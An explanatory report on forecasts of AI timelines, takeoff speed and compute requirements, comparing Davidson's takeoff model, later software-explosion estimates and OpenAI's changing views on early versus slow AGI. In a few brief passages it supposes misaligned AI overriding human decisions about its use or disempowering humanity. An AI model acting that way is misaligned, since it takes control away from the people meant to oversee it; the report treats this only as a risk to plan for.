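# Planning for worlds where advanced AI arrives early and takeoff is fast

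## What are AI timelines, takeoff speed and compute requirements?

Planning for advanced artificial intelligence usually starts from two estimates. An AI timeline is the time from now until AI reaches some stated milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. A forecaster may expect very powerful AI within five years after a gradual climb, or around 2060 after a last stretch of only a few months. Both estimates depend on a third, the compute requirement, which is the amount of computation needed to train such an AI.

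Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. A plumber who listens to a rattling pipe, works out the fault and decides on a repair is doing cognitive tasks, and only the purely physical part of the job is excluded. Many narrower systems that together cover the full range of cognitive tasks would also count as AGI.

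### Timelines and their milestones

A timeline means little unless the forecaster names the milestone, because AI could reach the commonly used ones years apart. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, lists several milestones in order. The first is the Automated Coder, which the group described in a 2026 update as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Full automation of AI research comes later, because it also requires AI to match the best human researcher at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. After that comes AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a somewhat stricter standard than AGI as defined above. The last milestone is superintelligence,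 AI that very significantly surpasses humans across the board.

Other forecasters define the milestone by AI's effects on society. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to change civilisation. He offers several rough markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because people want most plans to produce results before it, and plans that come to fruition later are likely to be heavily disrupted.

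Forecasts that look comparable can therefore concern different events. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, while Ord puts the chance of transformative AI over the next five years at about 20%. The estimates differ partly because the two disagree, and partly because Greenblatt is forecasting a laboratory that can run without its researchers while Ord is forecasting a changed society.

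The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the AI Futures Project reports that the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

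None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered it, but they were still right to bring ropes for the stretch with poor visibility. The terms are useful for planning well in advance but become less useful as the thresholds get close. A single year is also a poor summary of a forecast. It is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened, and the range around it can be very wide. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

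### Takeoff

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. His median estimate for its length is about three years.

AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and reorganise their work so that AI could take the task over, and if they could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority. For example, an AI might be able to settle insurance claims. If insurers would profit from rebuilding their procedures around it and could do so in ten months, the task counts, even if no insurer chooses to do it. The task would not count yet if the rebuilding would take four years, however good the AI is at settling claims.

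An AI can perform a task if one copy can do it. But to automate the task, there must also be enough computer chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does that work now. Davidson found that the chip requirement usually shifts his results by less than a year.

He says the choice of 20% as the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could bring AI to 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimates roughly that AI able to do 20% of the work could add about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour.

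One could instead measure takeoff by economic growth, for example as the time from the year world output grows by 5% to the year it grows by 30%. Statisticians already collect those figures, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the percentage of all cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and the list of tasks changes as new kinds of work appear. Davidson still prefers the share of tasks because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy keep economic growth low. A measure based on output would then miss the takeoff.

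Other writers use "takeoff" for a later period. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project usually counts from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Suppose that AI reaches the 20% mark in January 2030, automates coding in January 2032, could automate everything in January 2033 and becomes superintelligent that July. Takeoff would then last three years by Davidson's definition, eighteen months by the AI Futures Project's and six months by Bostrom's. This report uses Davidson's definition below unless it states another start or end.

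The period between AGI and superintelligence matters because it would give people time to get used to AI slightly better than themselves before they face AI that is far better. Davidson's best guess is that it will last less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. Once AGI exists, its owners could run many copies of it as AI researchers, multiplying the effort put into improving the software.

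### Growth in capability and growth in impact

All of this concerns what AI could do, but what it actually does in the economy may follow a different schedule. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates capability takeoff from impact takeoff, which he counts from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95%. If AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, he expects capability takeoff to last about three years and impact takeoff about ten.

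The longer figure rests mostly on precedent and on guesses about politics. Computers and the internet took decades to visibly affect economic growth. Workers and firms that stand to lose out will try to block the change, and many people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines even when they have strong evidence that the machines are safe. Davidson says he is not confident in the longer figure, and he lists factors that point to a shorter one. A company with very capable AI might use it mainly to speed up its own research and not sell it widely until it has something superhuman, in which case the economic effects would come late and all at once. Superhuman AI could also help remove the obstacles, for instance by honestly persuading regulators to let it cure diseases.

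Inside AI companies, the two kinds of takeoff should stay close together, because the researchers know the tools, have no customers to win over, face little regulation of their internal work and gain a great deal from faster progress. Someone watching the wider economy may therefore see little change while research is already accelerating. Davidson estimates a roughly 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, equivalent to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, before there is AI that could disempower humanity. He excludes AI's work on AI research from the $3 trillion, and he calls the probability especially shaky.

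If AI systems were misaligned, human decisions about where to use them would limit their impact only until the systems could override those decisions and tried to. Their impact could then grow much faster than their capability had grown.

### Compute

During training, computers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training material. Developers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

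A raw count of operations doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms may be equivalent to ten with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP in 2025 would then amount to 10²⁶ effective FLOP, since a developer using the 2020 algorithms would need ten times as many operations to get an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an equivalent definition, in which effective compute is the compute used multiplied by the factor by which a new technique reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability.

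A tenfold efficiency gain over five years now looks modest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. They range from compute requirements halving about every eight months to efficiency quadrupling each year. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes between 20 and 27 months.

Effective compute in the largest training run can grow because developers spend more money, chips do more operations per dollar, or algorithms improve. These gains multiply, so if a company doubles its budget, buys chips that do 1.5 times as many operations per dollar and uses algorithms that are three times as efficient, its next run has nine times the effective compute of its last.

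This growth has to reach the compute requirement, which is the amount of training compute that would have been enough for experts in 2020 to build AGI with the algorithms of the time, given two to five years to experiment with that much compute. Because the requirement is defined by 2020 algorithms, it stays fixed, and later improvements in algorithms count as progress towards it. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP. A company that uses 10²⁷ physical FLOP with algorithms a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020 has reached the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP, which is one order of magnitude short.

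Nobody knows how much compute it will take to train AGI. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP, at a time when developers had already completed a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴. He built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which based its estimates on the compute needed to train something like a human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks there is now better evidence, and instead extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The concept of a compute requirement assumes that AGI will come from scaling up and improving current machine learning. If AGI needs an entirely new approach, or if the main constraint is data, a FLOP requirement is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. Cotra's framework leaves some probability that no amount of compute would have been enough.

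Training AI that could do only 20% of cognitive tasks requires less compute than training AI that could do all of them. Davidson calls this difference the effective FLOP gap.

### Four combinations

Advanced AI could arrive early or late, and takeoff could be fast or slow, which gives four kinds of future. They differ in how much time people have before takeoff and during it.

| | Fast takeoff (about a year or less) | Slow takeoff (several years or more) |
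|---|---|---|
| **AGI early (within a few years)** | A few years before takeoff, then months | Little or no time before takeoff, then a few years within it |
| **AGI late (decades away)** | Decades before takeoff, then months | Many years before takeoff, and many more within it |

The upper left is the early-fast world. The upper right shows that timeline and takeoff speed are not fully independent, because the time until AGI includes the takeoff. If AGI is four years away and takeoff has not begun, takeoff cannot last longer than four years. For a fixed date of AGI, a slower takeoff also has to start sooner, which gives people more time during takeoff but less time before it.

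Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a similar two-by-two matrix in a 2023 essay, although he measured takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. He wrote that many at the company thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines that opinion and argues that late arrival with an equally slow takeoff is still better in the abstract, because people get as much time during takeoff and more before it. The case for early arrival therefore depends on which combinations are likely to occur.

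Planners can prepare both in the years before takeoff and in the months during it, so having little time in one period would matter less if they had plenty in the other. A low compute requirement may shorten both periods.

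## Why would a low compute requirement bring AI early and make takeoff fast?

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that a low compute requirement for AGI makes it arrive earlier and shortens takeoff. AGI arrives earlier because the effective compute of the largest training run is rising and will reach a low requirement sooner than a high one. Takeoff is shorter because a low requirement limits how much harder AGI can be to train than AI that can do only 20% of cognitive tasks, and because takeoff begins while developers can still enlarge their training runs quickly.

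In Davidson's model, AI becomes able to automate nearly all cognitive work in 2038 if the compute requirement is about 10³³ FLOP, in 2044 if it is 10³⁶, and in 2050 if it is 10³⁹. Multiplying the requirement by a million therefore delays this by only twelve years, partly because AI speeds up research along the way.

### The ceiling on the gap

When Davidson wrote, AI was nowhere near doing 20% of the world's cognitive work. He judged that even a training run of roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times larger than any at the time, would fall short of that level. If he was right and AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the effective FLOP gap between the 20% level and AGI must be smaller than nine orders of magnitude. If AGI needs only 10³¹ FLOP, the gap must be smaller than four orders of magnitude, which rules out a gap of six that the higher requirement would allow.

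This ceiling rules out a wide gap when the requirement is low, but the gap can also be narrow when the requirement is high. For example, AI might be unable to do much of the work until 10³⁵ FLOP and then be able to do all of it at 10³⁶. AGI would then arrive late, but takeoff would still be fast.

Within the ceiling, the size of the gap is mostly guesswork. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, meaning AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% AI, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. Progress in language models suggests a gap near the middle of that range. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude.

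Differences in human brain size suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held far beyond the observed range, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which Davidson thought would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

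The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity, but AI's strengths differ from people's. AI can memorise enormous amounts and never loses concentration, so it may take over many tasks long before it can do the rest. As a historical parallel, Davidson suggests in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that people may by now have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks their ancestors did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. The methods they used did not bring them close to automating everything.

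The messiness of ordinary jobs, however, is a reason to expect a narrow gap. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms have arranged the work for one person who knows the whole context. Firms would normally take years or decades to rearrange it so that a machine could do part of it. If AI improves too quickly for that, the first AI that can take over 20% of the work with little rearrangement may have to be almost as capable as one that can take over the entire job.

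The ceiling argument also works in reverse, and Davidson includes the reversed version in his best case for a slow takeoff. Someone who is confident that the gap is six orders of magnitude, and who agrees that 10²⁷ FLOP would not reach the 20% mark, should conclude that AGI needs more than 10³³ FLOP. Evidence for a wide gap is then evidence against a low requirement. Low requirements and wide gaps remain incompatible, so early AGI still goes with fast takeoff, but that combination becomes less likely.

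### Room to use more of the world's chips

A developer can enlarge a training run by waiting for better chips, waiting for factories to make more chips, or taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. Taking a larger share is quickest because it requires money but no new factories. However, a company that uses 1% of the world's AI chips for one training run can only get ten times the compute by moving to 10%, and at most 100 times by using all of them.

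Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could still raise the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run by three or four orders of magnitude. He expected this room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, as training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips. If the compute requirement is low, AI reaches the 20% mark early, when the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and developers can cross much of the gap just by using more of them. If the requirement is high, developers will probably have used up most of this room before takeoff starts.

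The two effects reinforce each other. A low requirement narrows the gap, and a larger share of chips might then cover most of it. Davidson attributes most of the simulated takeoffs that last under a year to this combination and to the possibility that AI has already automated a good part of AI research by the time it reaches the 20% mark.

### How long the crossing takes

Takeoff time is roughly a distance divided by a speed:

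**takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute**

Both quantities are in orders of magnitude. The three factors in effective compute multiply, so their growth rates add:

**growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent**

Davidson first calculated this as though people used AI only for demonstrations, so that it did no useful work and didn't help with research. He assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential and invest much more. Worldwide spending on compute would then double about every three years. FLOP per dollar would also double about every three years at first, and algorithms would become twice as efficient every 2.2 years. Together these give growth of a little over 0.3 orders of magnitude a year at the start and more later, as hardware research speeds up. Davidson used about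 0.4. As long as developers can also raise their share of the world's chips, the total is about 0.7.

Suppose that raising the share can increase effective compute by one order of magnitude in all. At these rates, that takes about three years, during which effective compute grows by about two orders of magnitude from all sources together. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, the remaining two take nearly five more years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, developers have crossed it by about the time the share stops rising, and takeoff lasts two to three years. Halving the gap cuts the time by roughly two-thirds because the whole crossing falls within the period of fast growth.

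### What automation adds

Once AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, developers will use it for more than demonstrations. If it takes over half of the tasks in a field of research, the researchers can spend twice as much time on the other half, so research goes at least twice as fast. It could go faster still because there may be far more AI workers than the people they replaced, but the tasks that only people can do will limit the speedup.

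According to Davidson, if AI does a fraction *a* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *a*) and at most 1/(1 − *a*)³. The upper bound depends on his guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow things down. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, 50% by between 2 and 8, and 75% by between 4 and 64. The speed-up grows from modest at the start of takeoff to very large near its end.

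In his simulations, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster. A short calculation gives the same figure. Let *x* be the fraction of progress to full automation that remains, so that takeoff runs from *x* = 0.8 to zero. If AI gives no help and *x* falls by one unit per period, takeoff lasts 0.8 periods. Suppose instead that AI's help makes progress 1/*x* times as fast. Each small step then takes *x* times as long, and the steps add up to 0.8²/2, or 0.32 periods. Takeoff is therefore 0.8/0.32 = 2.5 times faster.

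Davidson's full model starts from a slower baseline than his toy calculation. He modelled human investment in more detail, including bottlenecks the toy calculation left out, and this raised the estimate from eight years to about twelve. Adding automation reduced it to about five. He then allowed the inputs to vary, which produced his headline figure of three years.

### How much difference the requirement makes

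Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range of values. He then ran them again with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, because many people thought his original figure was too high. He also used his judgement to adjust the results for things the model omits. The table compares the two cases, with all takeoff figures conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

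| | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Simulated takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Simulated takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Simulated median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
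| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

In the model, lowering the requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward by about ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. The link is still fairly loose. Davidson thought takeoff was more likely than not to last over a year even with the low requirement, and he gave a one-in-four chance that it would last a year or less with the high one.

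Some of that one-in-four chance doesn't depend on the compute requirement. In the model, AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows, so Davidson added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under a year, mostly for the possibility of a sudden jump in capability that would carry AI across even a wide gap. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates in general by about 30%, because developers will need time to bring AI into their own research, gather data and move people to new work.

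The slow end of the range depends more heavily on the compute requirement. Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP. Anyone who expects AI to take decades to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it should therefore also expect AGI to be extremely hard to train, at least if compute matters most.

Part of the pattern in the table arises because Davidson set up the simulations so that low compute requirements tended to go with narrow gaps and fast growth in investment. He linked requirements to gaps because, if AGI needs a very large amount of compute, for example to train on tasks that take months, then AI that can do 20% of the work probably needs much less. He linked them to investment because spending grows more easily from a low base. But he suspected that he had made the correlations too strong.

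He also discarded any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, and drew the other inputs again. This numerical version of the ceiling argument reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about five years to about four. Takeoff shortened by a year because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

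The table therefore shows how much the requirement matters if Davidson's reasoning is right, but it isn't evidence for that reasoning. The ceiling depends on only two parts of the model, the observation that current AI falls short of 20% and the idea that compute is the right scale. The claim about chips also assumes that a developer can raise its share quickly, which it might be unable to do even when the chips exist. Both claims are weaker if compute is not the main constraint.

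Davidson called his probabilities "not robust", meaning that new arguments could easily change them a lot. The comparison is also between worlds with different compute requirements. If the requirement is held fixed, a slower takeoff makes AGI arrive earlier.

### Revisions since 2023

The inputs to the 2023 model are out of date, and most of the corrections make its AGI date earlier. The AI Futures Project reports that the model gave 2040 for AGI with Davidson's own settings, but that compute and algorithms have both since improved faster than he expected. With the newer data, the median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

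Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that effective compute has recently grown by about a factor of ten a year. That is one order of magnitude a year, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 in the toy calculation. If growth continued at that rate, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in four years and a gap of two in two years, without counting any help from AI.

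Their main subject is a later period, after AI can do all the research at an AI company. They suppose the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and they hold the number of chips constant, so all further progress comes from software. Their median guess is that software would at first improve eight times as fast as in recent years. Because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, this would be four times the recent overall pace.

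Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on what Davidson and Houlden call *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software enlarges the AI workforce enough to more than offset ideas becoming harder to find, so the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4, based on computer vision research. They raised it because better training also makes AI more capable, then lowered it because the number of chips is fixed and the easiest improvements will be gone. Their final estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

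At *r* = 1.2 and their other median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Progress later slows as software approaches the limit of what algorithms can achieve. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

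This changes the case for linking early AGI with fast takeoff. In the 2023 report, moving more of the world's chips into one training run is central to the fastest takeoffs, and a low compute requirement helps by leaving room for this. In the 2025 model, AI companies need no extra chips, so the last part of the rise in AI capabilities could be fast whether AGI arrives early or late.

A low compute requirement could slightly limit a fast takeoff by leaving less room for efficiency gains. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company trains its automated researchers with 10²⁸ FLOP, while a person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. AI would then have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to learn as efficiently as people do. If training took only 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. This difference would matter only if the limit on efficiency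 were fairly close, and they expect large gains beyond human efficiency.

In most simulations of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, most of the progress towards AGI also comes from software. Even so, shorter timelines go with faster takeoff in this model too, where takeoff is the period from automated coding to superintelligence.

Once AI has taken over AI research and only its research taste is improving, each doubling of research speed takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of the forecasters' simulations. Among the simulations in which AI outperforms a company's entire coding staff by 2027, the figure is 35%.

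Some settings in this model make AI's help with research more valuable both before and after coding is automated, so they shorten both the timeline and the takeoff. The forecasters also specified that AI that improves quickly at coding should tend to improve quickly at research taste. This model and the one in Davidson's report work differently and produce the same pattern through different causes, which is some support for the pattern, although the people who built each model put part of it in themselves.

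METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts only when AI will take over AI research. It treats research taste and software engineering as one skill, so it can't capture the further acceleration that superhuman taste might bring. Its author notes that takeoff could therefore be faster than the model predicts. The author also suspects that the length of coding tasks is too poorly defined to determine one of the important inputs, and prefers rough estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers.

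Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts the correlation between early AGI and fast takeoff in his own group's model. He argues that if AGI arrives late, the world will have built up a vast stock of chips, and the first methods that work will probably use them wastefully. AI researchers could then find large efficiency gains and run enormous numbers of copies at once, which might make a late takeoff extremely fast. Davidson's report adds that if AGI arrives early because the compute requirement is below about 10²⁸ FLOP, developers may not have enough compute to run the number of copies needed to speed up research very much.

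## Could early arrival go with a slow takeoff instead?

If late AGI would arrive in a world with a vast stock of chips, as Kokotajlo expects, then early AGI might have fewer chips to use and a slower takeoff. Altman argued along these lines in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that early AGI could be safer because developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning available compute that they could suddenly put to use. He still expected the final stages to go quickly, even if the transition started slowly.

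### The case for arriving early

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by two people outside OpenAI, sets out a fuller version of the argument. They tried to state the case as Altman would, although neither fully accepted it. They first argue that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and no single jump in capability outruns the existing safeguards. They then argue that early AGI makes such a takeoff more likely, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so giving up some of the earlier years could be a good trade. Finally, they argue that humanity could get through an early, slow takeoff safely, though they say they understand this part of the case least well.

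Their case that early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely depends on coordination and compute. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western. Most openly supported work on AI safety, and their enormous need for compute made them easy to identify. With more time, other companies could catch up or split off, and some of the leaders might be Chinese, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some support to the point about China. One of its two authors puts the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 80% if that happens by 2035 and 50% if by 2045.

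The supply of compute could jump if someone invents a much better kind of chip or investors suddenly provide far more money. Similarly, if governments banned large training runs for several years, chips would keep improving, and developers could make a very large leap when the ban ended. On this view, a leading company might do better to use up the spare compute now and accept earlier AGI in return for a more gradual takeoff.

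### Two kinds of spare compute

Altman's readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether early AGI means less spare compute. One commenter pointed out that developers could still make their training runs much larger, so if AGI came within a few years, much of the world's compute would be unused when it arrived. Another took Altman to mean that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, might be able to run it.

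These two quantities move in opposite directions. Davidson expected the first, the share of the world's chips that the largest training run doesn't yet use, to shrink over the 2020s, so that share is largest if AGI comes early. The second, the total stock of chips, keeps growing. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI available.

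But developers could use that stock before AGI arrived to get more out of weaker AI, for example by letting a model reason step by step or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Davidson thinks this alone could easily bring AGI forward by about five years if the compute requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP. Some of the overhang would then be gone before AGI arrived.

The strength of Altman's argument therefore depends on why AGI is late. If a ban or a long halt causes the delay, unused chips pile up and the argument is strong. If AGI is late because it is hard to build, developers keep using the chips as they become available, and the argument is much weaker. A forecaster who compares early and late AGI is mostly comparing worlds where AGI is easy to build with worlds where it is hard.

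Deliberately bringing AGI forward could also make takeoff faster, depending on how developers do it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats progress as the sum of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. If heavy spending gets AI to that level early, less of the progress has come from software, so more of the easy software improvements remain when AI starts doing the research.

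A bigger training run also leaves the developer with a bigger computer to run the finished AI on. In the model, 100 times the investment pays for training an AI ten times as large on ten times as much data. The computer that trained it can then run ten times as many copies as before to work on software. When the author tripled the rate at which developers used up their room to increase spending before takeoff, the top speed of progress during takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year.

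The author chose several inputs arbitrarily and calls these speeds illustrative. The speeds also cover only the explosive period after AI can do roughly 90% of cognitive work. One reader replied that the model underestimates the benefits of spending early, because the room to spend doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, and early spending gives it less time to grow. Still, the model shows why early arrival alone doesn't determine takeoff speed. Reaching AGI early through better software could use up the easy software improvements and slow later progress, while reaching it early through larger budgets could leave those improvements for AI to find all at once.

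### Whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff

The most important objection in the comments on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* was that a company can't simply choose its takeoff speed. The commenter thought the speed depends mostly on the technology, and that OpenAI's main influence is its ability to make AGI arrive sooner. Someone else agreed that companies probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff. A company that hurries is therefore fairly sure to lose years before takeoff, and may not get a slower takeoff in return.

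Another commenter thought the gamble could still be worth taking and illustrated this with made-up numbers. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, humanity might have a 1% chance of survival without acceleration and none with it. If spare compute and capital strongly affect progress and alignment is only tricky, acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

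On these figures, acceleration would still be the better choice even if the second world had only a 3% chance of being real. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed jump from 5% to 50%, and the commenter offered no evidence for its size. If acceleration made takeoff no slower, or made it faster as in the spending model, most of the gain would disappear.

Developers acting together have more choice about the speed of takeoff than one company does. Technology limits how fast they can go, but as a reader of the backfire model pointed out, they could go far more slowly than that limit if someone had control over the process. OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly rate of growth in AI capability. Such an agreement would slow takeoff directly, whether AGI came early or late. Early arrival could therefore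 favor a slow takeoff if it made agreement easier, which depends more on politics than on chips.

### What OpenAI says now

OpenAI's actions cast doubt on the 2023 argument almost from the start. Commenters on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* noted that Altman was raising money to manufacture more AI chips, which would add to the overhang he had warned about. One thought ChatGPT's release had greatly intensified the race between companies, making coordination harder. Another defended OpenAI, recalling that it had delayed GPT-4's release partly to avoid speeding up the field.

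By February 2026 Altman expected something closer to the early-fast world. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as calling AGI "pretty close" and expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful. In August he said that everyone had been too ambitious on timelines and that the transition would be "smoother and slower", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. But he was talking about the inertia of customers and businesses, which delays AI's economic impact, not the growth of its capabilities.

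Later in the year he moved towards slowing AI deliberately. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that in September he agreed with Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, that companies needed to "pace the frontier". On 30 November he called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

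OpenAI therefore still wants a slow transition, but in these statements Altman doesn't repeat the claim that early AGI would help cause one. Coordination has also proved harder than the 2023 argument suggested. OpenAI said that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Companies are willing to make some pauses that hurt them competitively, but so far each has mostly decided for itself.

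### When the compute requirement is fixed

Davidson's own model provides a sounder reason to associate early AGI with slow takeoff. If the compute requirement for AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff makes AGI arrive earlier. When the gap between AGI and AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work is wider, developers reach the lower level sooner. That AI attracts investment and helps with research earlier, which brings AGI forward. In the model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years.

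This seems to contradict his other result, that easier AGI comes both earlier and faster. Both can be true, as an analogy shows in which the length of a journey represents the compute requirement and the part travelled by bicycle represents takeoff. Suppose someone has to travel 12 miles, walking at 3 miles an hour until they reach a bicycle and then riding at 12. If the bicycle is at mile 6, they walk for two hours and ride for 30 minutes. If it is at mile 3, they ride for longer, 45 minutes, but arrive 45 minutes sooner. If the journey is only 6 miles and the bicycle is still at mile 3, they arrive sooner still and ride for only 15 minutes.

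The table applies the same comparison to AI. The first two rows use rounded medians from Davidson's 2023 simulations, and the third applies his trade-off of three years for two. The forecast dates are outdated, so only the differences between the rows matter.

| | Compute requirement | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | Length of takeoff | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy AGI | 10³¹ FLOP | 2031 | 2 years | 2033 |
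| Hard AGI, narrower gap | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | 3 years | 2043 |
| Hard AGI, wider gap | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2035 | 5 years | 2040 |

Of the two hard cases, the one with the slower takeoff reaches AGI three years earlier. Its takeoff also begins five years earlier, so people get two more years during takeoff but five fewer before it. This helps preparation only if a year during takeoff is worth more than two and a half years before it. One commenter on the 2023 reconstruction reached a similar ratio through different reasoning, guessing that a six-month pause now would take away about three months of time later on.

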